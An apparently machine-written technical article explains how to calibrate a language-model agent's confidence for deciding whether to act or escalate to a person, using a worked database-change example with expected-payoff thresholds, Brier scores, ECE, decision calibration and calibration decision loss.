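# Training an AI system's confidence for the decision it will inform

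## Confidence, calibration and the decision to act

A confidence estimate is a number from 0 to 1 that a system gives as the probability of a stated event, most often that its own answer is correct. Weather forecasters have issued such estimates for generations, and much of the theory for judging them came from their work. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can produce them too. These estimates matter more in practice as companies deploy language models as agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, and observe each result before choosing the next action. Before each action, a person or a program has to decide whether the agent should proceed.

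Researchers have mostly trained models to report a general probability of being right, which readers can use for any purpose. They could instead train the confidence for the particular decision it will inform, such as whether to run a command, ask a person or stop. Whether that would be an improvement is an open question.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a coding agent proposes a change to a live database. Software reads the agent's confidence that the change is right, then either runs the change or passes it to a person. Running a right change scores +1. Running a wrong one scores −9, because somebody has to restore the records and deal with the outage. Asking a person scores 0.

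If p is the probability that the change is right, running it has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9, which is positive when p exceeds 0.9. That value is the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a higher expected score than the alternative. The agent gains half a point on average by acting at p = 0.95 and loses half a point at p = 0.85, even though the change is still far more likely to be right than wrong. If the penalty is k instead of 9, the threshold is k/(1 + k), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.99 for a penalty of 99.

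The idea is older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for a pattern recognition system that may reject an input, or decline to classify it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version of the problem, in which the best strategy is to abstain whenever the expected cost of a prediction exceeds the cost of rejecting. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, relate Chow's threshold to a ratio: the cost of rejecting minus the cost of being correct, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of being correct. In the database example, with gains written as negative costs, the ratio is (0 + 1)/(9 + 1), or one tenth. The agent should ask once the chance of error exceeds one in ten, which is equivalent to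 asking when its chance of being correct falls below the 0.9 threshold.

Language models do not reliably apply such a rule on their own. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models prediction tasks based on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, let it make a prediction, and then had it choose between implementing the prediction and escalating to a human. They took a model's implicit threshold to be the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This threshold was about 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B it exceeded 100 percent, because the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. No threshold is wrong in itself, since the prompts in this comparison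 did not say how much an error or an escalation would matter. But a model that acts at 55 percent would lose 3.5 points on average on each such database change. None of the eight is among today's strongest models, though size did not predict the threshold within the group.

### Judging a confidence estimate

A system's confidence is calibrated if the event happens in a fraction c of the cases to which it gives confidence c. Of 100 database changes rated 0.8, 80 should turn out right. If confidence is calibrated, a decision-maker can use the reported number directly as the probability when calculating expected payoffs. Confidence that matches accuracy only on average is not enough for this, because it can be far off in particular conditions. In the experiments of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80 percent, close to the true 78 percent, but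 in individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency. To compute it, one sorts cases into bins by confidence and weights each bin's gap by its share of the cases. If 45 of 50 changes rated 0.95 are right, and 25 of 50 rated 0.6 are right, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.075. The result depends somewhat on how one draws the bins. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that this choice can even change which method looks best.

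A perfectly calibrated confidence score can also be useless for deciding which changes to review. If 70 percent of an agent's changes are right and it reports 0.7 for every one, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But if a change needs a score above 0.9 to skip review, a person still has to review all of them.

A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse in expectation. The most common strictly proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0 and a lower score is better. If a change has a 0.7 chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. The absolute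 difference is not a proper scoring rule. In the same example, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.42 and reporting 1 gives 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. When the Brier score is used as a training reward, it is negated so that higher is better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose two right changes have confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right change has higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75; random ordering would give 0.5 on average. Halving all four confidences leaves the AUROC at 0.75, although the agent would now never act.

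A case from Lin and colleagues shows why one measure is not enough. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and state at each step its probability of finishing the task. The model tended to be more confident in the attempts that failed, so the AUROC was 0.293, worse than chance. They then fitted a standard correction that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies without reversing their order. The calibration error fell below 0.001, which is excellent on that measure alone. But the AUROC was 0.498, about chance, because the correction had flattened almost every report to the overall success rate of 11 percent.

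### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The most direct method is to have the model write a number as part of its text, called verbalized confidence. It works with any model and requires little extra computation, but Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, rounded figures. Developers who have access to the system's internals can use token probabilities, which the model assigns to the pieces of text it produces. Another approach is to sample several answers and measure how much they agree, which requires one run per sample. This suits agents poorly because one run can change the environment for the next, for example by deleting a file. A small classifier called a probe can also estimate correctness from the model's internal activations.

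Training can improve these numbers. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The standard reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer gets the same reward as a mistake. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced RLCR, which subtracts the Brier score of the model's written confidence from this reward. A right answer given with confidence 0.9 gets 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at confidence 0.9 but only −0.01 at confidence 0.1. The paper proves that the expected reward is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be correct and reports the true probability that it is correct.

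A 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after RLCR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 percent. On six datasets outside the training data, the improvement in ECE was smaller, from 0.46 to 0.21. With an average error of 0.21, the model's confidence is still a poor basis for a decision that depends on whether a probability is above or below 0.9.

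Stated confidence that is informative on question answering may not be informative on software work. *Does confidence gating work?*, a small study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, covered 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stated confidence was informative on structured question answering but of little value on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Both models are old, so the result may not hold for current coding agents, but it is a reason to test each deployment.

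### What a decision fixes

RLCR rewards a model for giving a general-purpose confidence score. The database decision determines four things that this score leaves open: which event the score predicts, which thresholds matter, what the alternative to acting would achieve, and who reads the score and what else they know.

"The change is right" could mean that this command does what the agent intended, or that the whole migration ends with a working system. A migration can fail an hour after a correct first command, or succeed after a mistaken one if the agent notices and rolls it back. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) argues for eventual success as the target, because long tasks allow many valid paths, which makes the correctness of a single step hard to define. The choice of target affects measured calibration. In ALFWorld experiments by Lin and colleagues,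 two models late in their attempts understated the chance that the current step was correct and overstated the chance that the task would succeed.

When an agent decides by a threshold, only the side on which a probability falls affects the action. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether a probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. ECE does not take the threshold into account. Suppose an agent rates 900 proposed changes at 0.6, of which 60% are right, and another 100 at 0.95, of which only 85 are right. Its ECE is only 0.01, but it loses 50 points on the changes it runs. A second agent rates the same 900 at 0.3, which is far too low, and a different 100 at 0.95, of which 95 are right. Its ECE is 0.27, but it gains 50 points. Its low ratings do no harm because an agent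 asks before running a change whether it rates the change 0.3 or 0.6.

A developer can also set the threshold after training. The agent gate in *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (2026) lets a fast model called System-1 make a decision only when its highest option probability meets a threshold, and otherwise passes the decision to System-2. Training aims for general calibration, using softened target labels to discourage extreme probabilities. One version sets the threshold using 153 examples of skills kept out of training, then applies it unchanged to every benchmark.

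The payoff of 0 for asking depends on an assumption about the person who reviews the change. Suppose she gets 95 percent of the referred changes right and the delay reduces the payoff by 0.2. Asking is then worth 0.95 − 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the agent should act only if its probability of being right is above 0.93. If she instead approves everything without reading it, asking gives the same result as acting, only later, so it never helps, however unsure the agent is. Research on learning to defer accounts for how well the expert performs. Lin and colleagues explain that the system should hand over a case when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. For agents, they use a broader quantity, the intervention advantage, which is the expected utility of intervening now minus that of letting the agent continue.

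A software gate, a person or another agent may read the confidence score. A gate only compares the score, say 0.85, with a threshold, say 0.9. A database administrator who sees 0.85 may also know that the table is a disused copy, or that payroll runs from it tonight, and should weigh the score differently in each case. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), experimenters interfered with the confidence that one agent passed to the next, and the receiving agent's own confidence got worse by Brier score in every scenario. When they marked the score as unavailable, the receiving agent judged the content instead and kept its accuracy, so a missing score may do less harm than a bad one.

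Should training take these four things into account, and if so, how? One can argue for leaving confidence general because one calibrated probability works with every threshold, including unforeseen ones. If the team adds a reliable backup and the penalty for a wrong change drops from 9 to 2, the threshold falls to about 0.67 and the model needs no retraining. One can also argue for training towards the decision because real models remain miscalibrated, and a reward that ignores the payoffs may leave the errors where they do the most harm. The answer may differ among the four. A developer can change a threshold after training with one line of code, whereas the training labels determine which event the model has learned to predict.

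## What a calibrated probability guarantees to a decision-maker

The case for a general confidence score rests on a theorem about calibration. If an agent's confidence is calibrated, a user who treats each number as the true probability and takes the action with the highest expected payoff will, on average, get the payoff they calculated. No other way of interpreting the number would give them a higher average payoff. This holds for any payoffs, so the developer does not need to know what users stand to gain or lose.

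The theorem covers any decision task, which is a set of available actions with a payoff for each action under each outcome. It has four premises:

1. The confidence is exactly calibrated.
2. The payoff depends only on the action and on whether the predicted event happens.
3. The decision-maker knows nothing about the case except the confidence.
4. The choice of action does not affect whether the event happens.

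### No surprises and no regrets

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call the two guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets". For a binary event, both follow in a few lines. Take all the cases to which the agent gives confidence c. Let u(a, 1) be the payoff of action a if the event happens and u(a, 0) its payoff if the event does not happen. A decision-maker who trusts the number expects action a to pay

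c × u(a, 1) + (1 − c) × u(a, 0).

Because the confidence is calibrated, the event happens in a fraction c of the cases where the system reports confidence c. If the decision-maker takes action a in all of these cases, the utility is u(a, 1) in a fraction c of them and u(a, 0) in the rest. The average utility is therefore c·u(a, 1) + (1 − c)·u(a, 0), which is the expected utility the decision-maker would calculate by treating c as the probability of the event.

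The decision-maker chose the action that makes this expression largest, so no other action has a higher average payoff over these cases. A rule that uses only the confidence must treat these cases alike, and mixing actions at random gives only a weighted average of their payoffs. Trusting the confidence is therefore at least as good as any other such rule at each confidence level, and so at least as good overall.

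In the database example, 95 of 100 changes rated 0.95 are right. If the agent runs all 100, the right ones earn 95 points and the wrong ones lose 45, which leaves 50, or half a point per change, as the agent would have calculated in advance. This advance calculation is useful because outcomes can be slow or impossible to collect. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) calls the no-surprises property "accurate loss estimation" and gives the example of a hospital that cannot follow up all its patients.

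*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) also proves the converse, that confidence must be calibrated if trusting it is the best policy for every decision task. Suppose changes rated 0.85 are right 95 percent of the time. A team with a threshold of 0.9 asks a person and earns 0, when treating the 0.85 as 0.95 would have earned it half a point. Whenever the stated and observed frequencies differ, some threshold lies between them, and a decision-maker with that threshold loses by trusting the number. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) credits this equivalence to work by Foster and Vohra in 1997. Calibration is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a developer to give every user the same number and tell them all to take it at face value.

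### When the premises fail

Gopalan and colleagues say that we cannot realistically expect exact calibration from real predictors. Suppose an agent gives each change in a set a 0.92 probability of being right, but only 85 percent are right. The team expects to gain 0.2 points per change but loses 0.5. The loss is a surprise, and also a regret because asking would have earned 0.

Miscalibration causes no regret if the stated and true probabilities are on the same side of the threshold, but the payoff can still differ from what the decision-maker expected. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which a forecaster states a 0.4 chance of rain on days when the true frequency is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.8. Someone who earns 1 point for a correct umbrella decision and 0 otherwise has a threshold of 0.5, so they make the better choice on both kinds of day,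 but they expect an average of 0.6 points a day and get 0.8. Researchers have developed measures of the payoff lost to miscalibration, and this loss can be far smaller than the expected calibration error.

Calibration is also hard to verify near a high threshold. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time only breaks even on the database task. If a team tests 100 of its changes, there is about a 6 percent chance that 95 or more will be right, and the agent will then appear to earn at least half a point per change. A model's stated confidence can also depend on how the prompt asks for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and a choice between answering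 and passing. The rank correlations between formats were weak, ranging from −0.07 to 0.25. Larger and newer models may be more consistent, but a developer should check calibration with the exact prompt that the deployed agent will use.

The premise about payoffs can fail when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose nine wrong changes in ten lose 5 points and the tenth loses 45, so the average loss is still 9. If severity is unrelated to confidence, the team can use the average. But suppose the agent gives high ratings to routine-looking edits of critical tables, so that every wrong change rated 0.95 loses 45 points. Running 100 such changes then yields 95 − 225 = −130 points instead of 50, even though exactly 95 are right. A calibrated probability that a change is right doesn't measure how bad a wrong change would be. The premise also fails when the score is the probability that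 a single command is correct but the payoff depends on whether the whole migration works.

The theorem is also limited to average payoffs, and people care about more than the average. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, contrasts an agent that maximizes its average payoff with a risk-averse one that maximizes the payoff it can secure with a given probability. If that probability is 95 percent, the risk-averse agent runs a database change only at confidence 0.95 or above. It uses this threshold whether a mistake loses 9 points or 900, because its criterion limits how often failures happen but ignores how severe they are. Simeone therefore suggests also looking at the average payoff in the worst cases. Such rules can still use a calibrated probability, but the proof above does not cover them.

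The third premise, that the decision-maker knows only the confidence, is often false when a person decides. Suppose 100 changes have confidence 0.95. All 60 that affect ordinary tables are right, but only 35 of the 40 that affect payroll are, so the confidence is calibrated over the whole group. Running everything earns 50 points, but a person who can see the table's name will ask about the payroll changes and earn 60. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes more generally that calibration can fail once one conditions on features available at decision time. Multicalibration, a stronger property, requires calibration within each of many such groups. Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, argues that without outside information the claim that calibration suffices for good decisions can "border on tautological". Organizations usually keep a person involved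 because they expect that person to know something the model does not.

An action can also change the outcome. Suppose migrations rated 0.95 do succeed 95 percent of the time, but only because an administrator watches them and fixes problems. The team can still correctly calculate what it currently earns, so there is no surprise. But if the team stops watching because of the 0.95 rating, the success rate may fall. The proof of no regrets compares different actions on the same set of outcomes, so it fails when the outcomes depend on the action.

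### Calibration without information

Even when all four premises hold, the no-regrets guarantee compares only rules that use the same number, and that number may be almost useless. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster can give a 60 percent chance of rain for a day when another gives 30 percent. Both can be calibrated because they group the days differently.

Suppose an agent's changes are right 80 percent of the time. One calibrated predictor reports 0.8 for every change, so the team asks about every change and earns 0. A second predictor, also calibrated, reports 1.0 on half the changes, all of which are right, and 0.6 on the other half, of which 60 percent are right. The team runs the first half, asks about the second, and earns an average of 0.5 points per change. An oracle that knew every outcome would earn 0.8.

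*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) points out that an agent acting on calibrated forecasts never does worse than it would with the base rate alone. But this minimum can be low, and a forecaster needs no skill to guarantee it. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, argue that calibration is no test of expertise because a forecaster can make its calibration error arbitrarily small even if it knows nothing about the next outcome and an adversary chooses the outcomes. Hu and Wu explain that the forecaster has to randomize. If the adversary could predict its forecasts, it could prevent the event whenever the forecast was above 0.5 and cause it otherwise.

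A decomposition published by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973 separates calibration from information within the Brier score. Consider again the cases with confidence c, and suppose the event happens in a fraction f of them. Their average Brier score is (c − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaging over all levels of confidence gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average of (c − f)². It measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between f and the overall base rate, and it is high when the forecaster sorts cases into groups with very different success rates. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the cases, so it is the same for every forecaster. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), other proper scoring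 rules split in a similar way, and a better-informed forecast has higher resolution.

In the example, uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The constant predictor has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.16. The second predictor also has zero reliability error, but its groups succeed at rates of 1.0 and 0.6, each 0.2 away from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and its Brier score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

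Suppose a third predictor sorts the changes into the same two halves but reports 0.8 for the half that is always right and 0.4 for the other. Its reliability error and resolution are both 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.16, the same as the constant predictor's. Like the constant predictor, it earns nothing at a threshold of 0.9. But a developer can repair it with a table that changes 0.8 to 1.0 and 0.4 to 0.6, after which it earns 0.5 per change. A table can't help the constant predictor, because it reports the same probability for every change.

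Reversing the labels does not change resolution. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that has the highest possible resolution even though it reports 0 whenever the event happens and 1 whenever it does not. The backwards scores in the household-task experiment described earlier therefore held some usable information, but the order-preserving correction removed most of it by flattening the scores.

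A language model's stated confidence can have a low calibration error and still never be high enough to act on. Ghosh and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions of which the models got 28 percent right. Stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), 0.033 against 0.068, but sampling agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never exceeded 0.5 after recalibration, so an agent that required a confidence of 0.9 would never have acted on it.

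Some of the missing information may already be inside the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared the written confidence of reasoning models from two families with a probe on their internal activations. The probe had almost no reliability error and higher resolution than the written confidence, which was systematically too high. A table of corrections could fix the overconfidence, but the developer could raise the resolution only by training the model to write a more informative number or by using the probe.

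A constant forecast is also a useful baseline for judging more capable models. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked models for the probability of events on the prediction market Polymarket, giving them only the question, without search or market data. On questions resolved after June 2025, always forecasting the base rate gave a Brier score of about 0.216. Four Claude models, all since superseded, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. This improvement of 0.024 to 0.033 is the amount by which resolution exceeded calibration error. Even with a score of 0.19, most of the uncertainty remained. Models with access to search would probably do better.

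### Which calibrated predictor?

The theorem gives good support to one part of the case for general confidence. If its premises hold, a team loses nothing by keeping the forecast separate from the payoffs. But the theorem does not show that every calibrated predictor suits the team equally well. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that a calibrated predictor can be more useful to one decision-maker than to another.

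The database example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a new calibrated predictor reports 0.9 on four fifths of the changes and 0.4 on the rest. The table gives the average payoff per change for this predictor and the two earlier calibrated ones.

| | Always 0.8 | 1.0 on half, 0.6 on half | 0.9 on four fifths, 0.4 on one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 9, threshold 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
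| Penalty 2, threshold 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Penalty 1, threshold 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The last two predictors have the same reliability, resolution and Brier score. When a mistake loses 9 points, the predictor that reports 1.0 or 0.6 is worth half a point per change, because it identifies changes that are safe to run. The one that reports 0.9 or 0.4 is worth nothing at that penalty, because running a change at 0.9 only breaks even. At the lower penalties, the 0.9-or-0.4 predictor is better, because it identifies changes that are likely to fail. If a model can learn only one of these ways of sorting changes, the developer can't choose between them by calibration or Brier score, and needs to know which thresholds the users will have.

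## Calibration defined for a given set of decisions

No real agent's confidence is exactly calibrated, so a developer needs to know how much a given error matters. A larger error can matter less than a smaller one. Suppose the database agent states 0.88 for changes that are right 92 percent of the time, an error of 0.04. It asks a person and earns 0, but running the changes would have earned an average of 10 × 0.92 − 9 = 0.20 points each. If it states 0.50 for changes that are right 60 percent of the time, the error is 0.10, but the team loses nothing because the agent should ask at either probability.

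When the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of 0.9, the loss is ten times the distance from the true probability to 0.9, whatever the stated value. For changes that are right 92 percent of the time, an agent that states 0.10 loses the same 0.20 points as one that states 0.88. Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence here, because an overconfident agent can lose 9 points per change, while an underconfident one loses at most 1, by asking about changes that are always right.

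### Decision calibration

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, which introduced decision calibration, deals with forecasts over several outcomes. A database change might succeed, fail and roll back cleanly, corrupt some records or take the service down, and a forecast q gives each outcome a probability. A decision-maker has a loss ℓ(a, y) for taking action a when the outcome is y, and a decision rule δ that picks an action for each forecast. The forecasts are decision-calibrated for a set of losses and rules if, for every loss and every rule in the set,

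E[ℓ(δ(q), Ŷ)] = E[ℓ(δ(q), Y)].

Here E is the average over all cases, Y is the actual outcome, and Ŷ is a hypothetical outcome drawn from the forecast. The left side is the loss a decision-maker can calculate in advance, and the right side is the loss they will incur. Usually one chooses a set of loss functions and considers the decision rules that are optimal, according to the forecasts, for at least one of them.

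The equation must hold for each loss combined with every rule, including rules that suit somebody else's losses. This is why decision-makers who trust the forecasts have no regrets. They use the rule with the lowest calculated loss, and because every rule's true loss equals its calculated loss, no other rule in the set would have done better on average.

The database agent forecasts only whether a change is right, and the thresholds in the set determine how much calibration it needs. Suppose every team that uses the agent earns 0 by asking and has a threshold between 0.85 and 0.95. For each threshold t in that range, the average confidence of the changes rated above t must equal the fraction of them that are right. Comparing two nearby thresholds shows that the same must hold for the changes rated between them, so confidence must be calibrated throughout the range. Above 0.95, only the average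 confidence has to be correct. Below 0.85, nothing is required, because no team acts at that confidence. The agent that states 0.88 instead of 0.92 therefore fails, but the agent that states 0.50 instead of 0.60 passes.

An agent that states 0.50 confidence in changes that are right 97 percent of the time also passes, although a team with a threshold of 0.9 forfeits 0.7 points on each of them. Comparing the rules does not reveal this loss because every rule in the set leads to asking about those changes.

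### From all decision-makers to those with few actions

If the set contains every possible loss, decision calibration becomes distribution calibration, which requires that among the cases with forecast q, the outcomes occur with exactly the frequencies in q. This is because the set then includes the loss of someone who reports a probability for each outcome and is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Their best action is to copy the forecast, so they act differently for every forecast. Another loss can then penalize errors at one particular forecast and ignore the rest, so any discrepancy, at any forecast, affects some loss in the set.

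Checking this requires data on every forecast the system might issue, and the number of possible forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Even if a forecaster only marked each outcome as likely or unlikely, there would be about a thousand possible forecasts for 10 outcomes and a million for 20.

Developers therefore often settle for confidence calibration, which covers only the probability of the most likely class. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* proves that this is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either name a class or say "I don't know", whatever the loss from abstaining. Their choice is similar to the one between running a change and asking about it. Confidence calibration is not enough for a doctor choosing among treatments, because confusing a harmless condition with a cancer can matter much more to the doctor than confusing two harmless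 conditions.

A stronger guarantee is practical because most people choose among only a few actions. Someone with K actions divides the possible forecasts into K regions, one for each action. The boundaries between regions are flat because expected loss is linear in the probabilities. Any discrepancy such a person could notice appears as a gap between the average forecast and the average outcome in at least one region. Decision calibration for everyone with K actions can therefore be checked by searching for the division with the largest gaps.

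Flat divisions are simple enough that one set of N samples can test all of them together. With C outcomes, the estimation error is at most of order K^(3/2) × C/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the data requirement grows polynomially with the number of outcomes. The saving applies to forecasts with many outcomes. For a single yes-or-no event, every threshold is already a two-action decision, so exact decision calibration for all two-action losses is the same as ordinary calibration.

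Once the loss is fixed, the forecasts can also be much coarser. If they are decision-calibrated for everyone with K actions, one can replace all the forecasts that lead to the same action with their average. This leaves at most K different forecasts, which are exactly distribution-calibrated and lead to the same actions as before. The database agent could report one number for all the changes it should run and another for those it should ask about, and its team would earn just as much. But a team with a different threshold could not recover the original forecasts from these two numbers.

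### Correcting an existing predictor

The same paper gives a recalibration algorithm that starts with a trained predictor and repeats two steps. First it finds the division of forecasts into K regions that has the largest gaps between forecasts and outcomes. Then it shifts every forecast in a region by that region's average gap. Suppose an agent rates 100 changes at 0.95, of which only 85 are right, and its other ratings are accurate. The division with the largest gaps separates those 100 changes from the rest, so the algorithm lowers their rating to 0.85. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent now asks about them and no longer loses an average of half a point on each.

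The algorithm stops when the remaining gaps are below a tolerance ε, which takes on the order of K/ε² rounds. It has to stop because each correction reduces the squared error of the forecasts, which cannot fall below zero. Finding the worst division exactly is computationally difficult, so the practical version uses soft boundaries that gradient descent can adjust.

The researchers tested the recalibration method on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven categories, with a neural network that was about 90 percent accurate. In one test, a hospital chose between treating and not treating. Before recalibration, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the network's probabilities implied. Afterwards, the true and predicted losses almost matched. The researchers also drew 500 loss functions at random, each with three actions. The average and worst gaps between predicted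 and true loss both fell within about five rounds, and by more than with Dirichlet calibration, an existing method. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points.

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the algorithm still reduced the gap. But it helped less, and its corrections were more likely to fit chance patterns in the data, even with 40,000 images for recalibration. Dirichlet calibration did much worse at that scale.

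In the skin-lesion tests, recalibration mainly helped people predict their losses and reduced those losses only slightly. Better predictions help a hospital plan, but they are weaker evidence that decision calibration leads to better choices. The tests also used random loss functions, which may differ from those of real users.

### Cut-offs on a numerical quantity

Some decisions depend on a quantity. A team might run a migration now if it will probably lock the table for less than ten minutes, and otherwise wait until night. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studies forecasts that give a probability distribution for such a quantity. The usual calibration requirement is that the true value falls below the forecast's 90th percentile 90 percent of the time, and likewise for the other percentiles.

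Forecasts can meet this requirement on average and still mislead the team. They might be too optimistic about migrations that look quick and too pessimistic about those that look slow. Since the team runs only the ones that look quick, it would see more long locks than it expected.

Threshold calibration requires the percentiles to be right within the groups that such cut-offs create, such as all migrations with at least a 90 percent forecast chance of finishing within ten minutes. Sahoo and colleagues show that this is exactly what people need to predict the loss from any decision of this type. In tests on hospital scheduling and resource allocation, their algorithm for achieving it made predicted losses more accurate without making the decisions worse.

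### The payoff lost to miscalibration

Calibration can also be measured by how much people would gain from correctly reinterpreting the forecasts, rather than by whether they can predict their losses. Hu and Wu call this payoff loss, for one fixed task, the calibration fixed decision loss. It is the average increase in payoff when the decision-maker replaces each stated confidence with the frequency observed at that confidence and chooses again.

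Payoff loss can be zero even when the payoff differs from what the decision-maker expected, as in the umbrella example. Which of two agents has the lower payoff loss can also depend on the threshold. The two agents from earlier each rated 1,000 changes. The first rated 100 changes at 0.95, though only 85 percent of them were right, and the second rated 900 at 0.3, though 60 percent were right. Their other ratings were accurate. The table shows how many points each agent loses through miscalibration over all 1,000 changes.

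| | First agent (ECE 0.01) | Second agent (ECE 0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty 9, threshold 0.9 | 50 | 0 |
| Penalty 2, threshold 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty 1, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 180 |
| Penalty 0.5, threshold 0.33 | 0 | 360 |

A developer who does not know the task can use the maximum payoff loss over all tasks whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Hu and Wu call this the calibration decision loss (CDL). The limits on payoffs are needed because multiplying every payoff by ten would also multiply the loss by ten. CDL is zero only if confidence is exactly calibrated. Hu and Wu show that it is related to the expected calibration error by

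ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The database task shows why the upper bound holds. Miscalibration lowers the payoff only if the threshold lies between the stated and true probabilities. The distance from the true probability to the threshold is then no greater than the calibration error, and the loss is 10 points per unit of that distance. The payoff loss is therefore at most 10 × ECE. The model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 on one set of questions and 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets. If these figures carried over to database changes, an ECE of 0.03 would limit the loss to 0.3 points per change. With an ECE of 0.21, the limit would be 2.1 points, which is more than even a perfect agent could earn.

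The lower bound comes from a task in which the action is to name a probability a, and the payoff is 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The payoff loss for this task is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which is the reliability term in the decomposition of the Brier score. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so this loss is at least ECE².

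The two bounds are far apart, since an ECE of 0.01 allows a CDL anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.02. If an agent states 0.99 for changes that are always right, its CDL is of the same order as its ECE, because a user whose threshold is just above 0.99 never acts. But if its confidence takes 100 evenly spaced values, used equally often, and each is 0.01 too high, the CDL is at most 0.0008 by Hu and Wu's result. Any one threshold falls between the stated and true probabilities for only one of the 100 values, so only a small part of the total error affects any single user.

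Hu and Wu show that the maximum loss over all tasks is at most twice the maximum over two-action tasks, in which the choice depends on a single threshold. A developer can therefore learn most of what CDL measures by plotting payoff loss against the threshold.

Kleinberg and others introduced a weaker measure, U-calibration, in 2023. It is the most that any user could gain by replacing every forecast with the overall base rate. It never exceeds CDL, and it can be zero even when CDL is large. Suppose half of an agent's changes are right, and the agent states 0.75 confidence for all of those and 0.25 for the rest. No user would do better with a constant forecast of 0.5, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a database team with a threshold of 0.9 asks about every change and earns nothing, when it could have earned an average of half a point per change by treating 0.75 as certainty.

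CDL is also easier to reduce than ECE when forecasts are made one at a time and an adversary chooses the outcomes. Hu and Wu give an algorithm whose expected CDL after T forecasts is at most of order log T/√T. An earlier result shows that no algorithm can guarantee that ECE shrinks faster than T^(−0.472), which is slower than log T/√T.

### Estimating the loss from a sample

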